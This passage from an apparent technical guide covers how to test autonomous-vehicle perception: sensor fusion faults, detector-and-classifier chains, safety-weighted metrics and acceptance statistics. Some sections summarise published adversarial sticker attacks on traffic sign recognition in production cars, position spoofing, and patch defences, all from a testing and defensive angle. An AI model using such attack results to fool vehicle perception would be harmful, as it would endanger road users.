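| One sensor noisy or dirty | Compare with the other sensor alone | Camera noise, which is common in low light | Droplets or snow on one sensor, bad weather on both |
| Sensors misaligned by 0.5 and 1 degree | Score distant objects separately | If resources allow | If resources allow |
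| One sensor delayed by 50 and 100 ms | Score moving objects separately | If resources allow | If resources allow |

For every cell, the tester runs the fusion system and, where they exist, its camera-only and LiDAR-only versions on the same data. The tester should report the misses and false detections for each class at the vehicle's threshold, the errors in position, height, heading and velocity, and the gain from fusion, which is negative when one sensor alone performs better than both together.

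The manufacturer can simulate most sensor faults by editing recorded data. Blanking a camera, deleting a sector of the point cloud, or shifting one recording by 50 milliseconds is easy and quite realistic. For weather, however, the manufacturer needs recordings from real fog, rain and snow with both sensors running, at least for the top right cell.

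## Testing systems that chain a detector and a classifier

Some perception systems run two models in sequence. A detector finds a traffic sign or traffic light, and a separate classifier labels the crop, the part of the image inside the detected box. Heindrich's tests seem well suited to this classifier, because a crop shows one object and has one right label. But the classifier receives only what the detector has found and framed, so testing it alone can give a very misleading picture of the whole system.

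### Why some systems use two models

Detecting most road users matters more than classifying them correctly. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, point out that a vehicle that mistakes a car for a pedestrian can still stop in time. But detecting a speed limit sign does not help if the vehicle then reads 80 instead of 30. For such cases, they suggest passing the detected box to a separate classifier. *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise describes traffic light recognition as two steps, locating each light and then determining its state.

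A separate classifier can also use more detail. If a detector shrinks a full-HD image from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide, a traffic light 15 pixels wide shrinks to 5. The classifier's crop can come from the original image, where the light is still 15 pixels wide. Separate models are also easier to repair. One proposal in *Generalized Traffic Light Classification Architecture*, an online discussion among developers, lists the ability to troubleshoot and tune each stage on its own as an advantage.

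A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN also proposes regions and then labels them, but developers train both stages as a single model. The second stage works on features from the shared backbone instead of a crop of the original pixels, and the tester receives one list of labelled boxes and computes one mAP. In a chain, developers train the models separately, usually on different images, and connect them afterwards. Autoware's *Training and deploying models*, part of the documentation of an open-source driving system, gives separate instructions for training the traffic light detector. Because the models in a chain are separate, the tester can save the crops that pass between them and find out which model caused an error.

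### A traffic light pipeline, step by step

Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception* documents such a chain in Apollo 2.0, an older version of Baidu's open-source driving software. It works like this:

1. The software looks up the vehicle's position on a detailed map, which stores the corners of every traffic light as points in space.
2. It calculates where the lights ahead should appear in the images from a telephoto camera and a wide-angle camera. It chooses the telephoto image if that camera can see all the lights.
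3. Because the calculated position may be wrong, it marks a larger search region around it.
4. A detector looks for lights in this region. The software keeps the boxes that best match the expected lights in position, shape and detection score.
5. A classifier gives each box a probability for red, yellow, green and black. If the highest probability is too low, the output is black, which here means "uncertain" as well as "switched off".
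6. The last step corrects the colour over time. If the classifier is uncertain, the software can briefly keep the last definite colour. It also changes a yellow that follows a red back to red.

The system uses the map to determine which traffic lights to look for. A junction may have a dozen lights, as TIER IV's *Detection* explains, but only a few apply to the vehicle's lane. The map also reveals some misses. A detector without a map returns nothing when it misses a light, just as it would on a road without lights. Apollo's map shows that a light should be there, so Apollo can report "unknown", and the planner can stop the vehicle.

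This protection works only if the map and the vehicle's position are correct. Autoware's *category traffic light* warns that the software skips lights whose subtype is missing from the map, so the camera doesn't detect them. Temporary lights at roadworks may not be on the map, which is why a developer in *Generalized Traffic Light Classification Architecture* wanted the detector to search the whole image. In *Fooling Perception via Location*, Tang, Shen and Chen found in simulation that a position error of a few metres could make Apollo 5.0 read the light at the next junction or find no light.

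Autoware uses a similar chain. It enlarges the search region to allow for vibration and camera calibration errors. Its default setting covers a total error of 1 degree, or half a degree either way, which is about 0.9 metres at 100 metres. If the camera shakes more than that on a rough road, a distant light can end up outside the region, where even a perfect detector would miss it. If the detector finds nothing, it returns a box of size zero, and the classifier reports the colour as unknown.

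Apollo's documentation can't replace a test of the assembled system. According to one passage, the software skips the correction over time when the detector finds no light. According to another, the correction handles an "unknown" status by looking up the last definite colour. These passages may describe different cases, but a tester can find out what the software does by hiding a light for a few frames and recording the output.

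### Multiplying detection and labelling

A chain gets an object right only if the detector finds it and the classifier then labels it correctly:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{detected}) \times P(\text{right label} \mid \text{detected})$$

The second factor is the label accuracy among the detected objects only. Suppose a system for reading traffic signs has these results:

| Condition | Detected | Right label if detected | Correct overall | Wrong label | Missed |
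|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.931 | 0.019 | 0.050 |
| Fog | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.595 | 0.105 | 0.300 |

Fog lowers the detection rate by 26% and the label accuracy by 13%, but the share of signs that the system both detects and labels correctly falls by 36%. A manufacturer that tests each model separately and tolerates a drop of up to 30% would therefore approve a chain whose overall drop exceeds that limit.

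Like the classification success ratio, the product doesn't show which factor has changed. Missed and misread signs also have different consequences. A vehicle that misses a sign may continue under the old speed limit or use the limit stored in its map, while one that misreads the sign may act on a limit that doesn't apply anywhere nearby. The tester should therefore report the last two columns separately.

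The formula also leaves out false detections. If the detector mistakes a round advertisement for a speed limit sign, the classifier receives a crop that has no correct label. A classifier trained only on signs must still assign it a sign class, possibly with high confidence. The tester has to count these cases separately, for example per hour of driving.

### Why accuracy on hand-cut crops misleads

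The detector's result on street images can be multiplied by the classifier's accuracy only if the classifier was tested on crops that the detector produced, rather than on a standard set. Autoware's documentation gives a test accuracy of 99.81% for one of its classifiers, measured on 10,000 images of Japanese traffic lights, but doesn't state whether people or the detector chose the edges of the crops. If people did, the figure can't be used as the second factor in the formula.

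A detector's crops are less accurate. If a box has the right size but is a third of its width too far to the right, its IoU with the sign is exactly 0.5, so the sign counts as detected under the usual rule. But the crop lacks the left third of the sign, so a speed limit of 120 may look like 20. Boxes that are too large add background or even a second traffic light.

The detector also determines which objects enter the calculation. In fog, it mostly finds the near ones, which are easier to label too. Suppose there are 1,000 signs in fog and, to isolate this effect, assume that all the detector's boxes fit perfectly:

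| Distance | Signs | Detected | Label accuracy | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 640 | 600 | 90% | 540 |
| Far | 360 | 100 | 55% | 55 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 85% of detected signs | 595 |

If people cut out all 1,000 signs from the foggy images, the classifier would label 774 (77.4%) correctly. Multiplying this accuracy by the detection rate gives 0.70 × 0.774 = 0.542, which is lower than the true value of 0.595. Using the accuracy on clear crops instead gives 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.686, which is too high.

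This selection also makes it hard to compare two versions of a system. If a better detector found all 1,000 signs, the label accuracy among detected signs would fall from 85% to 77.4%, even though the classifier hadn't changed. But the share of all signs that the system detects and labels correctly would rise from 59.5% to 77.4%. Someone who looked only at the label accuracy might wrongly conclude that the new detector had made the system worse.

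### Three tests for the chain

A tester needs to measure the classifier on perturbed crops, the classifier on the detector's own crops, and the whole chain.

**Perturbed crops.** The tester shifts, enlarges, shrinks or cuts off the annotated boxes by known amounts to measure how large a box error the classifier can tolerate. These amounts should match the detector's errors on real images, including the larger errors in bad weather. Otherwise the classifier may pass a test with 5% shifts and then receive crops that are off by 20%.

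Testers should add fog, blur and noise to the full image before the software crops out the detected object for the classifier. If the classifier expects an image 224 pixels wide, a traffic light 20 pixels wide is enlarged about 11 times. The enlargement turns camera noise into large blotches. Noise added afterwards stays fine-grained, so it doesn't reproduce what the classifier would receive on the road.

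**Real detector crops.** The tester runs the detector, matches its boxes to the annotated objects and measures label accuracy on the matched crops. The tester scores the unmatched crops separately to measure how often the classifier rejects false detections and how often it labels them confidently. To separate the effect of the boxes from that of the weather, the tester can also crop the same objects by hand. If the classifier labels 91% of the hand-cut crops correctly but only 85% of the detector's crops of the same signs, badly placed boxes account for the 6-point drop. Comparing hand-cut crops of detected and missed signs shows how much easier the detected ones were to classify.

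**The whole chain.** Here the tester feeds in complete recordings and compares the final output with every annotated sign or light. For traffic lights, this includes the map, the vehicle's position and the correction over time. It is the only one of the three tests that measures what the planner receives, but a bad score doesn't reveal the cause. The results of all three together usually do:

| Perturbed crops | Detector crops | Whole chain | Likely cause |
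|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The classifier can't handle imprecise boxes. Training it on shifted crops may help. |
| Good | Poor | Poor | The detector's boxes are worse than the perturbations, or many crops are false. |
| Good | Good | Poor | The detector misses objects, or the fault lies in the map or the correction over time. |
| Poor | Good | Good | The perturbations were harsher than the detector's real errors. |

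The score for the whole chain should distinguish wrong answers from "unknown". Suppose two systems each process 1,000 images of red lights. One reports 950 as red, 45 as unknown and 5 as green. The other reports 970 as red, 10 as unknown and 20 as green. The second has the higher accuracy, but it would report a red light to the planner as green four times as often.

### Traffic sign recognition in cars on sale

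Manufacturers rarely give outsiders access to the crops inside their systems, so independent testers can often test only the whole system. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 this way in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They drove past stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs and checked whether the car displayed the sign when the driver needed it. The software is closed, so it is unknown whether any of the cars use a separate classifier.

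The signs carried printed stickers meant to make them undetectable. The team had reproduced three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and generated each on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. The team tested each combination three times.

Only 2 of the 30 combinations hid the sign. Both involved a stop sign in front of the same car, and both worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar academic models.

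The cars look much more robust than academic detectors, but the evidence for each car is limited. If all three runs of an attack fail, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is still 0% to 71%. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is closer to an upper estimate than a minimum, because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

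### How remembered signs change the result

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars keep signs in memory after the signs disappear from view. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for 1 or 3 seconds, hid it for up to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker would typically have deleted the sign after at most 3 seconds. These cars seem to store the sign's position until they have passed it.

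This makes sense for a stop sign, which doesn't move or change meaning. A traffic light can change a second later, so Apollo keeps an old colour only briefly.

With such a memory, an attack that hides a sign has to succeed during the whole approach, whereas an attack that invents a sign needs to succeed only once. Divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let $x$ be the chance that the attack works in any one of them. If the stretches are independent,

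$$P(\text{sign hidden}) = x^m \qquad\qquad P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1 - (1-x)^m$$

With $x = 0.5$ and five stretches, the chance of hiding the sign is 3.1% and the chance of making a false one appear is 96.9%, although the two attacks would look equally strong if measured per frame.

Real attacks work better at some distances than at others. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the success rate $f_i$ in each of $n$ distance ranges and combine the rates into an estimate for the whole system:

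$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (f_i)^{\,d/(n v t)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance at which the car would normally first detect the sign, $v$ is its speed, and $t$ is the time it needs to memorise a sign. The exponent is the number of memorising stretches in each distance range. Averaged over several speeds and values of $t$, the estimates for attacks with full access to the detector were:

| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a system with memory |
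|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a single detection is enough for the car to store the sign in memory. For the attacks in SIB, hiding a sign worked better than inventing one when results were averaged over frames, but the memory reversed this order for the whole system, with estimated success of 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for inventing.

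The estimate depends heavily on $t$, the time the car needs to memorise a sign, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. At 30 mph, the formula gives RP2 a success rate of 15% if $t$ is one second, but only 2% if it is half a second. The formula also assumes the stretches are independent. If the same glare or the same sticker affects several stretches in a row, hiding a sign is easier than the formula predicts.

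Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on the real cars. The car without a memory resisted all six attacks on stop signs, and the car that two attacks fooled had one. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones probably matter at least as much. The low test speed also favoured the cars. At 5 mph, the limit on the rooftop car park where the team drove, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. At 30 mph it takes less than 4 seconds and gets far fewer chances to detect the sign.

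Memory has a similar effect in bad weather. If the earlier system, which detects 70% of signs in fog and labels 85% of those correctly, gets five independent looks at each sign, the chance that it misses the sign every time is only $0.3^5$, or 0.2%. But if it keeps the first label it assigns, it stores a wrong one in 15% of cases. Its overall success rises from 59.5% to almost 85%, but more looks can't raise it above 85% because they don't correct wrong labels. The tester should therefore check what happens when later looks contradict the first, and should score both the stored sign and the individual frames.

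### Using a classifier to check a detector

The arrangement can also run the other way, with a robust classifier looking for objects that the detector has missed. Xiang and Mittal built DetectorGuard on this idea to protect detectors against patches that hide objects. It works in three steps:

1. An ordinary detector returns its boxes.
2. A classifier examines small windows all over the image and marks where it finds an object of any class. Each of its features depends on an area of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can corrupt only a few of them.
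3. The software compares the marked areas with the boxes.

| Detector | Classifier | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Object | The detector's box |
| Box | Nothing | The detector's box, because the classifier misses many objects |
| No box | A large marked area | An alert instead of any boxes |
| No box | Nothing, or a few scattered marks | Nothing at that place |

Classifiers with a guarantee against patches are much less accurate than ordinary ones, so a detector built from one would perform badly. DetectorGuard avoids this problem because its classifier never removes or relabels a box. The classifier's misses therefore do no harm on clean images, and only its false alarms matter.

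To certify an object, the tester first checks that the detector finds it in the clean image. Then, for every possible patch position, the tester assumes that the patch erases all the classifier's evidence it can reach. If enough evidence remains in every case to mark a large area on the object, an attacker can't make both models fail. The system will either return a box that covers at least part of the object or raise an alert, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

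The table gives the results with YOLOv4 as the detector. The patch measured 32 by 32 pixels, about 0.6% of the image. The last three columns show the share of objects with a guarantee, depending on the position of the patch:

| Dataset | AP without and with DetectorGuard | Clean images with a false alert | Patch far from the object | Patch near the object | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
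| VOC | 92.9 → 92.4 | 4.0% | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| COCO | 73.6 → 73.4 | 1.6% | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| KITTI | 93.1 → 92.4 | 1.7% | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |

On KITTI, a patch on the object itself leaves almost no guarantee, partly because 44.6% of the objects there are smaller than the patch. When Xiang and Mittal replaced YOLOv4 with a simulated detector that makes no mistakes on clean images, the guarantee for distant patches on KITTI rose only from 30.6% to 32.0%. A better detector would therefore help very little, and further progress has to come from the classifier. The same substitution is useful for testing any chain, because it shows the most that improving one model could achieve.

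These figures count an alert as a success, although the system then abstains and gives the planner no boxes for any object in the image. At 10 frames per second, a false-alert rate of 1.7% on clean images would mean one false alert about every six seconds on average. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a vehicle could return control to the driver after an alert. A driverless shuttle can't do that, and even an attentive driver would soon switch off a system that handed back control so often. An attacker might also provoke alerts to stop the vehicle. The tester should report how many certified objects the system detects under attack and how many only trigger an alert, since the planner gets positions only for the detected objects.

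The guarantee covers only hidden objects. Xiang and Mittal propose returning to the usual order to defend against invented objects, with the detector first and then a robust classifier that relabels every box and removes those it labels as background. They describe this as a strong practical defence but offer no proof. It also makes the errors of the two models multiply again, because a classifier that mistakes a pedestrian for background deletes a correct detection.

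### From a component to an emergency brake

In an emergency braking system, the chain runs from perception to the brakes. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a defined use.

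A component's recall can overstate the share of collisions that the brake prevents. Suppose a component eventually recognises 95% of pedestrians, but only 80% while the car can still stop. Its recall in the usual sense is 95%, but the brake can prevent at most 80% of the collisions. If the brake responds properly in 98% of those cases, it prevents at most 78.4%. False detections need a separate argument, because braking suddenly when the road ahead is clear can cause a rear-end collision.

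A safety case for a component has to state what it requires of the rest of the vehicle, such as how quickly the brakes respond and the maximum speed at which the system operates. If the manufacturer later fits weaker brakes or raises the maximum speed, the detector's test scores stay the same but may no longer support the safety case's conclusion.

### Driving models without a separate detector

End-to-end driving models turn camera images directly into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Such a model may return no boxes, labels or crops, so a tester can't compute recall or average precision, or examine the crops. The tester can only observe the model's behaviour, much as Wang and colleagues could only observe the dashboard display.

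The tester can still find out whether the model reacts to an object by running the same scene with and without it. Suppose a pedestrian steps onto the road in 100 simulated scenes, and the tester repeats each scene with the pedestrian removed:

| Behaviour | Scenes |
|---|---|
| Brakes only when the pedestrian is there | 81 |
| Brakes in both versions | 11 |
| Brakes in neither version | 7 |
| Brakes only when the pedestrian is absent | 1 |

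The model braked for 92 of the 100 pedestrians, but in 11 of those scenes it would have braked anyway, perhaps because the car ahead slowed down. So only 81 scenes are evidence that it responded to the pedestrian. The 12 scenes in which it braked with no pedestrian present are closest to false detections, although it may have had another good reason to brake in some of them.

Corruption tests work in a similar way. The tester makes the fog in each scene denser until the model brakes too late to stop, and records the visibility at that point. The test has to run on a test track or in a simulator that responds to the model's commands. In a recorded video, a pedestrian comes closer at the same rate whether the model brakes or not, so the tester can see when the model first reacts but not whether it would avoid the collision.

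Finding the cause of a failure is much harder. A model that doesn't brake may have failed to detect the pedestrian, estimated the distance wrongly or predicted that the person would stop at the kerb. If the developers provide access to the model's internal features, the tester can train a small network to predict the positions of pedestrians from them. If its predictions are accurate on new scenes, the features contain the information, but the part of the model that plans the path may still not use it. If they are inaccurate, the small network may have been too weak to extract the information. The tester can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time, such as moving the pedestrian closer, turning them to face the road or giving them brighter clothes, and checking which change makes the model brake.

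## Turning test results into an acceptance decision

An assessor has to decide whether a vehicle may drive on public roads, and none of the scores described so far is enough to decide this. Missing 5% of objects may be harmless if the missed objects are parked cars behind the vehicle, but not if they are pedestrians in front of it. The assessor also has to judge how well a few hundred tests represent years of driving, and whether the evidence meets the legal requirements.

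### Weighting objects by danger

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give every object a weight between 0 and 1, which they call its criticality. They assume that the vehicle and the object keep their current speed and direction, and compute three values: the distance $d$ between them now, the smallest distance $r$ they will reach, and the time $t$ until they reach it. Each value becomes a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as the value approaches a limit:

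$$\kappa_d = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d^2}{D_\text{max}^2}\right)$$

The factors $\kappa_r$ and $\kappa_t$ work the same way, with limits $R_\text{max}$ and $T_\text{max}$. If the object is moving away, both are zero. The weight combines all three:

$$\kappa = 1 - (1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)$$

Ceccarelli and Montecchi then replace the counts in recall and precision with sums of weights. Safety-weighted recall $R_S$ penalises dangerous misses, and reliability-weighted precision $P_R$ penalises false alarms that could make the vehicle brake:

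$$R_S = \frac{\sum_{TP}\kappa'}{\sum_{TP}\kappa + \sum_{FN}\kappa} \qquad\qquad P_R = \frac{\sum_{TP}\kappa}{\sum_{TP}\kappa' + \sum_{FP}\kappa'}$$

Here $\kappa$ uses the annotated position and velocity, and $\kappa'$ uses the detector's estimates. Both measures stop at 1.

Suppose a shuttle drives at 36 km/h with sensors that cover all directions, and the limits are 30 metres, 5 metres and 4 seconds. Four pedestrians are standing still. They are the only class in the test, so mAP equals AP:

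| Pedestrian | $\kappa_d$ | $\kappa_r$ | $\kappa_t$ | Weight | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m ahead, will be 1 m away in 2 s | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 1.00 | Missed | Found |
| 21 m behind | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | Found | Found |
| 24 m behind | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | Found | Missed |
| 27 m behind | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | Found | Missed |

If neither detector raises false alarms and both estimate positions and velocities correctly, detector 1 has an mAP of 0.75 and detector 2 has an mAP of 0.50. But detector 1 missed the one person the shuttle could hit. Its safety-weighted recall is 1.06/2.06, or 0.52, compared with 1.51/2.06, or 0.73, for detector 2.

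The weights also separate harmful false alarms from harmless ones. If detector 2 reports a pedestrian who doesn't exist, its ordinary precision is 0.67 wherever the false detection appears, but its weighted precision is 0.60 if the false detection is in the shuttle's path and 0.89 if it is 27 metres behind the shuttle.

The numerator of $R_S$ uses the detector's own estimates, so exaggerating one danger can make up for missing another. Suppose detector 1 gets the velocities wrong and treats the three pedestrians behind the shuttle as approaching, which raises their combined weight from 1.06 to 2.06. Its safety-weighted recall then rises to 1.00, although it still misses the person in front. Its weighted precision falls to 0.51, so an assessor could detect the problem if both measures were reported. Using the annotated weights in the numerator, as in the denominator, would avoid it.

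The weight also reaches 1 for any object on an exact collision course, however much time remains. A car 45 metres ahead that drives 0.1 metres per second slower than the shuttle gets full weight, although the two would not collide for seven and a half minutes.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested nine 3D detectors on the cars in nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of the three limits. They computed a critical average precision from $P_R$ and $R_S$ and compared the resulting ranking with the ordinary one. When box centres had to be within 0.5 metres to match, the ranking changed for 567 combinations, each time in only two or four positions. When they could be up to 4 metres apart, it changed for 1,425. The choice of detector can therefore depend on the limits, so the assessor should derive them from the vehicle's speed and braking distance before seeing any results.

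### Measuring the effect on the planned path

Another way to find out whether an error matters is to give the detector's output to a planner. Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, compared the criticality weights with planning KL divergence (PKL), a measure by Philion and colleagues that does this. The planner runs once with the annotated objects and once with the detected ones. Each time, it gives a probability to every position $x$ where the vehicle might be at a future time $t$. PKL measures how far the two sets of probabilities, $p_t$ and $q_t$, differ:

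$$\text{PKL} = \sum_t \sum_x p_t(x)\,\ln\frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}$$

A PKL of 0 means the detector's errors didn't change the plan. In the scene with the shuttle, suppose the planner considers one future moment and two positions, stopped before the pedestrian or past them. Given the annotated objects, it assigns these positions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Detector 1 misses the pedestrian, so the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9, and its PKL is $0.9\ln 9 - 0.1\ln 9 = 1.76$. Detector 2 misses two people behind the shuttle, which probably leaves the plan unchanged and gives a PKL of 0.

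PKL needs no hand-chosen weights, but it inherits the planner's faults. If the planner ignores cyclists, a detector can miss every cyclist without penalty.

Rønnestad and colleagues examined one nuScenes scene closely, in which the recording vehicle turns right at a junction while two cars pass in front of it. They ran two LiDAR detectors, PPT and SSN, and then edited the output. The weighted F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of $P_R$ and $R_S$, so higher is better, whereas a lower PKL is better:

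| Edit to the detector's output | Weighted F1, PPT | Weighted F1, SSN | PKL, PPT | PKL, SSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.955 | 0.68 | 3.67 |
| One phantom car added | 0.633 | 0.845 | 20.74 | 5.17 |
| Nearest car removed | 0.556 | 0.799 | 4.50 | 3.31 |

The measures rank the detectors differently on the unedited output. PPT reported two phantom cars almost in front of the vehicle, which lowered its weighted precision to 0.53 but hardly affected the plan. Removing the nearest car from SSN's output improved its PKL. An assessor who relied on PKL alone would conclude that missing this car made the vehicle slightly safer.

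The two measures also disagreed across 894 unedited samples, where their rank correlation was only 0.32. It reached 0.60 when the team removed detected cars and considered only scenes with at most four. PKL was more sensitive to phantom cars, and the weighted F1 to missing ones. Rønnestad and colleagues recommend using both, which seems sensible. But they compared the two with each other and not with collisions, so their results can't show which is right when the measures disagree.

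### Whether detection scores predict driving

The direct way to validate a detection score is to install several detectors in the same driving system, run the same routes with each, and check whether better-scoring detectors lead to better driving. Schreier, Renz and colleagues did this in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), with 16 detectors in the CARLA driving simulator. The nuScenes detection score predicted driving performance better than average precision did. They also warned against relying only on planner-based measures.

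The first result may arise because the nuScenes score measures errors in position, heading and velocity, and a planner uses all three quantities. But a correlation across detectors only helps to choose between them. If the vehicle drove badly with all 16, the score could still rank them perfectly, but the top rank would not justify accepting the best one. An acceptance criterion has to refer to something the vehicle must do, such as stopping in time.

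### A criterion based on stopping distance

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, proposed such a criterion in February 2026. The team works at NIST, the US standards institute. In their scenario, a car approaches a stop sign, and its perception has to be confident in the sign before the car reaches its stopping distance:

$$\text{stopping distance} = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 f}$$

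Here $s$ is the speed in km/h, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction between tyres and road. At 48.3 km/h (30 mph) with a reaction time of one second, the car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt ($f = 0.75$) and 51 metres on wet asphalt ($f = 0.25$).

Five detectors trained on COCO process every image, and the software averages their confidence scores for the stop sign, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. The average must reach 0.75 before the car is within stopping distance of the sign and must not fall below 0.75 as the car gets closer. Vassilev and colleagues chose this threshold for this scenario, not as a universal safety limit.

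They ran 972 simulated scenarios that combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog and two sun angles with four degrees of obstruction. A second set had 1,056 scenarios with more severe weather and altered signs. They also made a few real drives. Fog and a low sun did the most harm among the weather settings. Four cases show how the criterion works:

| Approach | Stopping distance used | Average confidence at that distance | What happened next |
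|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign, 30 mph | 25.6 m | About 0 | Above 0.75 only within 13.6 m |
| Simulated rain at night, same ambulance, 30 mph | 25.6 m | Close to 0 | Rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55, reached 0.75 at about 12.6 m |
| Real drive, person partly hiding the sign, 25 mph | 19 m | 0 | Above 0.75 just before 13 m |
| Real drive, person partly hiding the sign, 10 mph | 6 m | Above 0.75 | Had already fallen from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m, then recovered |

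In the last case, detection confidence was high at 28 metres, dropped, and was high again at the stopping distance, so a test at the stopping distance alone would have resulted in a pass. Requiring confidence to stay above 0.75 catches the drop, which might have made the planner stop braking.

Agreement between models can be a misleading measure of certainty. In the 25 mph drive, all five detectors missed the sign at the distance where the car should have begun to brake, so the spread between them was very small.

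The criterion is a clear improvement on mAP because it connects detection to the distance the vehicle needs, but it has three faults as applied here. The simulations used the dry stopping distance even in heavy rain, so a detector that recognised the sign at 30 metres would pass although the car might need 51 metres to stop. Averaging across detectors can also hide one detector's complete failure. If four report 0.95 and the fifth reports nothing, the average is still 0.76, but a vehicle that carries only the fifth would miss the sign. Finally, Vassilev and colleagues describe many scenarios as robust without giving the share that passed.

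### How many trials without a failure are enough

Suppose a detector passes every test of this kind. The result is consistent with a perfect detector, but also with one that fails occasionally and was lucky. If each trial fails with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which so much luck would have a probability of only 5%:

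$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 trials without a failure, the assessor can therefore claim a failure rate of at most 3%. A claim of at most one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. Every observed failure makes the requirement stricter:

| Failures observed | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to show at most 1% | Trials needed to show at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
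| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 63,000 |

A trial has to be one encounter, such as one approach to one pedestrian. Frames don't qualify, because their errors are correlated. Suppose a test contains 30,000 frames from 300 approaches, with 100 frames each. A rough correction divides the number of frames by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of frames per approach and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors:

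| Correlation between frames | Effective number of trials | Upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 594 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 300 | 1% |

Even a moderate correlation weakens the claim by a factor of 50. The approaches may also be related if they take place at the same junction, on the same afternoon or with the same three volunteers.

The bound is also no longer valid if developers retrain the detector on the cases it failed and then repeat the same trials, so the assessor needs new trials.

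### Why a list of corruptions isn't a sample of the road

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations in which the vehicle will drive. Testers who apply 15 corruptions at five severities choose the test conditions instead of sampling them, as Vassilev and colleagues did with their grid. If all 972 of their first scenarios had passed, 3/972 would give a bound of 0.3%, but that figure would apply only to the grid. A third of the scenarios use the highest of three fog levels, and no ordinary route has fog that dense a third of the time.

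To turn results from chosen conditions into a rate for the road, the assessor has to weight each condition by how often it occurs:

| Condition | Failure rate in the test | Share of the test | Share of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0% | 1/3 | 85% |
| Rain | 2% | 1/3 | 13% |
| Fog | 20% | 1/3 | 2% |
| Overall failure rate | | 7.3% | 0.66% |

The unweighted average of 7.3% greatly overstates how often this detector would fail on the road. The weighted average of 0.66% is the better estimate, but it doesn't show that the detector fails in one in five encounters in fog. A vehicle with this detector shouldn't drive in fog, so the assessor needs a separate limit for each condition.

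Conditions missing from the list are more dangerous still. Suppose 30,000 independent trials without a failure cover 99% of driving, and nobody tested the remaining 1%, which might be low sun on a wet road. The detector could fail every time in that 1%. The upper bound on the failure rate for all driving is then about 1%, a hundred times the 0.01% that the trials seem to support. A few trials in the missing condition would be more useful than another 30,000 in the familiar ones.

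### What the standards and the UN rules require

ISO 21448 (2022), the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that occur even though no part is broken. A typical case is a camera that works as designed but can't distinguish a pedestrian against low sun. The manufacturer has to look for conditions that trigger such failures, define acceptance criteria, and show that the remaining risk from known and unknown scenarios is low enough. The manufacturer also chooses the numerical thresholds, since the standard doesn't specify them.

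ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to machine learning in road vehicles. It requires developers to define safety requirements for the AI component, use suitable data, test the component and present an argument that connects the evidence to the requirements. It sets no minimum recall or mAP either.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes statistical and formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks in general, and the draft of its third part distinguishes between stability and correctness. The series sets no pass mark, so a manufacturer can follow these methods and still obtain a result far too poor for a car.

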